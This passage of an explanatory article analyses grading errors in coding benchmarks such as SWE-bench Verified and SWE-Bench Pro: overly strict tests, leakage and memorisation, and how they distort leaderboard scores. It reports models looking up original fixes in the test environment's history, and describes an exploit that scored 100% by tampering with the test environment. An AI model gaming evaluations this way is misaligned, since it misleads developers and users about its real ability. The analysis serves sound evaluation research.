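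Aggarwal and Hu tested this on stronger systems, using failed patches from the 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to loosen the tests on the flagged tasks, changing only requirements that the task description did not specify. Each loosened test still had to reject the unfixed code and accept the original fix. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix, 61% passed the loosened versions.

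Some patches would pass any weakened test, so Aggarwal and Hu also forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks, and the ones that Aggarwal and Hu inspected on four of the five fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of wrongful failures. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two that had flagged the tasks, which makes the check less independent.

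### One faulty test, every run and every model

A faulty test produces correlated errors. For example, a test that requires the name `get_annotation` rejects every patch that uses a different name, in every run and from every model.

Agreement between models can therefore mislead. On average, the top 30 submissions solved 88% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges didn't flag and 31% of those they flagged. The judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 submissions solved, but a reader of the leaderboard would reasonably conclude that those tasks were too hard for the models.

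If every patch that passed the loosened tests counted as a success, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks out of 500, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points. The 6.6 points that all submissions gain cancel when we compare two of them, but their gains can still differ by up to 5.4 points, and the leading submissions have similar scores. In Aggarwal and Hu's recount, 28 of the 30 changed rank, some by as many as ten places.

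These gains correct only wrongful failures. Aggarwal and Hu also cite SWE-ABS, which strengthened the tests and rejected about 20% of the passing patches from the top 30 submissions. We can combine the two results to estimate the net error roughly. From Aggarwal and Hu's figures, the 30 submissions had an average score of about 75%. If a fifth of those passes were undeserved, they raise the score by 15 points. Wrongful failures lower it by at most 9 points, since 1,331 patches, or about 44 per submission, passed the loosened tests. The average score would then be at least about 6 points too high, and the true rate would be at most about 69%.

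This estimate is crude because the two studies may have used different sets of top submissions, and the stronger tests may have rejected some correct patches. But it shows why correcting scores based on an audit of failures alone is misleading. Loosening strict tests can only raise scores, even when they were already too high.

The largest shared error would come from a fault in the grading software. Zhang and colleagues describe an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. It worked because the software ran the tests in an environment that the patch could modify, and accepted the results as valid.

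### Leakage makes the errors depend on the model

Faulty tests lower some models' scores more than others' because of leakage, which is a model's exposure in training to benchmark tasks or answers. The problems in both benchmarks' public tasks come from open-source projects, and anyone can download the original fixes.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each task in SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the task description. Given only the identifier of one task, Gemini 3 Flash returned the exact change and its line numbers. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model had memorised, so the results don't show which model benefited most.

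When a sound task has leaked, a memorized patch is still correct, so the verdict is right and θ for the benchmark is unchanged. However, inference from the benchmark to new tasks becomes less reliable, because the model has no memorized patches for them. On a task with overly strict tests, leakage changes the grader's sensitivity, because a model that has memorized the unstated detail the tests require will pass, while one that solves the problem in its own way will fail.

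OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model added it after recalling, in its written reasoning, that the software had gained such a parameter around version 4.1.

Suppose two models each write correct patches for 80% of the 500 tasks, but the tests for 82 of the tasks reject any correct patch that lacks a detail the task doesn't state. Model A has seen none of the answers. Model B knows the required detail for 31 of those 82 tasks.

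| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| Correct patches that pass | 334 of 400 | 365 of 400 |
| Sensitivity of the tests | 84% | 91% |
| Observed pass rate | 67% | 73% |
| Corrected with model A's sensitivity | 80% | 87% |

Models A and B are equally good, but B scores 6 points higher on the benchmark. Correcting both scores with A's error rates widens this false gap to 7 points. Correcting each score with error rates estimated from labels on that model's own patches would remove the gap, but someone would have to judge those patches without relying on the tests.

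A model can also find answers during the test. Datacurve's audit found that SWE-Bench Pro's test environment gave models the project's full history, including the original fix. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up the answer in more than 12% of the attempts Datacurve reviewed, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. These copied answers made up about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes. If Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each scored 60%, counting copied answers as failures would lower Opus 4.7 to about 49% and leave GPT-5.5 at 60%. Removing the later history from the test environment prevents this copying, but a model can still recall fixes it learned in training.

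AI companies know about the problem. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI attached a note about memorisation to the SWE-Bench Pro score when it launched GPT-5.5, and that Anthropic said in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 launch that screening had flagged some problems as possibly memorised. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with audit and leakage-check results, and with a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark.

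A second score that excludes the faulty tasks would help, but it depends on how the auditors chose which tasks to remove. For example, a model that passes 404 of the 500 tasks, including 31 of the 82 that OpenAI found faulty, would score 81% on the full set and 89% (373/418) without the 82. Because the auditors looked only at tasks that o3 kept failing, tests that accept wrong patches would mostly still be in the remaining 418. To avoid this bias, auditors would have to review a random sample of tasks, including ones that every model passes.
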